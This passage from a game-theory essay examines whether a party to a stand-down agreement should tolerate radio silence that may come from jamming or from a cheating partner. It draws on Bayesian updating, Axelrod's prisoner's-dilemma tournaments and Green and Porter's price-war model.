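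The wording of the instructions also needs testing, because telling language models about hidden messages seemed to make them cooperate less in the stag hunt experiments.

### A partner who blames the jammer

The main drawback of tolerating silence is that a partner who has broken the agreement can go quiet and blame the group in the hills. Suppose North stays stood down for 48 silent hours. If South is willing and somebody cut the line, North gets 4 a day instead of 2, a gain of 4 over the two days. If South has secretly rearmed, North gets 0 a day instead of 2 and loses 4. Tolerance is worthwhile if South is willing with probability at least 1/2. If standing down alone left North with -6 a day instead of 0, the loss would be 16 and the required probability would be 4/5.

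Silence lowers that probability. Suppose North's estimate starts at 0.9, and accidents or interference silence a willing South for a day one time in twenty. If a South that has rearmed goes silent one time in five, North's estimate after a silent day is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.02), or 0.69, and North can keep to the rule. If a rearmed South always goes silent, the estimate falls to 0.31 and North should rearm, whatever it promised. The 48-hour rule makes a rearmed South more likely to go silent, because silence no longer reveals that it has rearmed.

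Experience with the prisoner's dilemma suggests that people will exploit a forgiving rule. Axelrod ran tournaments in which programs submitted by researchers played the game against one another. "Tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two betrayals in a row, would have won the first. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it finished 24th because some of the new programs betrayed it just often enough to go unpunished. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) reached a harsher conclusion about firms that secretly agree to keep prices high but cannot see each other's sales. After prices fall, the firms have to fight a price war for a while, even though they know that probably nobody cheated, because otherwise they would all cheat.

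In the stand-down game, a South with normal payoffs gains nothing by cheating, so North doesn't need to punish it. But there is a small chance that South has different payoffs and would gain by cheating. North can limit its losses in that case by tolerating only, say, one long silence a month, though a disruptor may cause that silence and then use the next one to end the deal.

North can also limit which lapses it blames on jamming. A jammed radio explains a missing message, but not why South turned back a courier or why its fingerprints stopped appearing on a public record that it could still reach. Above all, it doesn't explain soldiers in trenches that South had agreed to leave. North could therefore promise to ignore a silent radio for 48 hours as long as its lookouts can see that the trenches are empty. South could then hide rearmament only if something such as fog also blocked the lookouts'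 view, and a disruptor who wants North to rearm would have to block that view as well as the radio.
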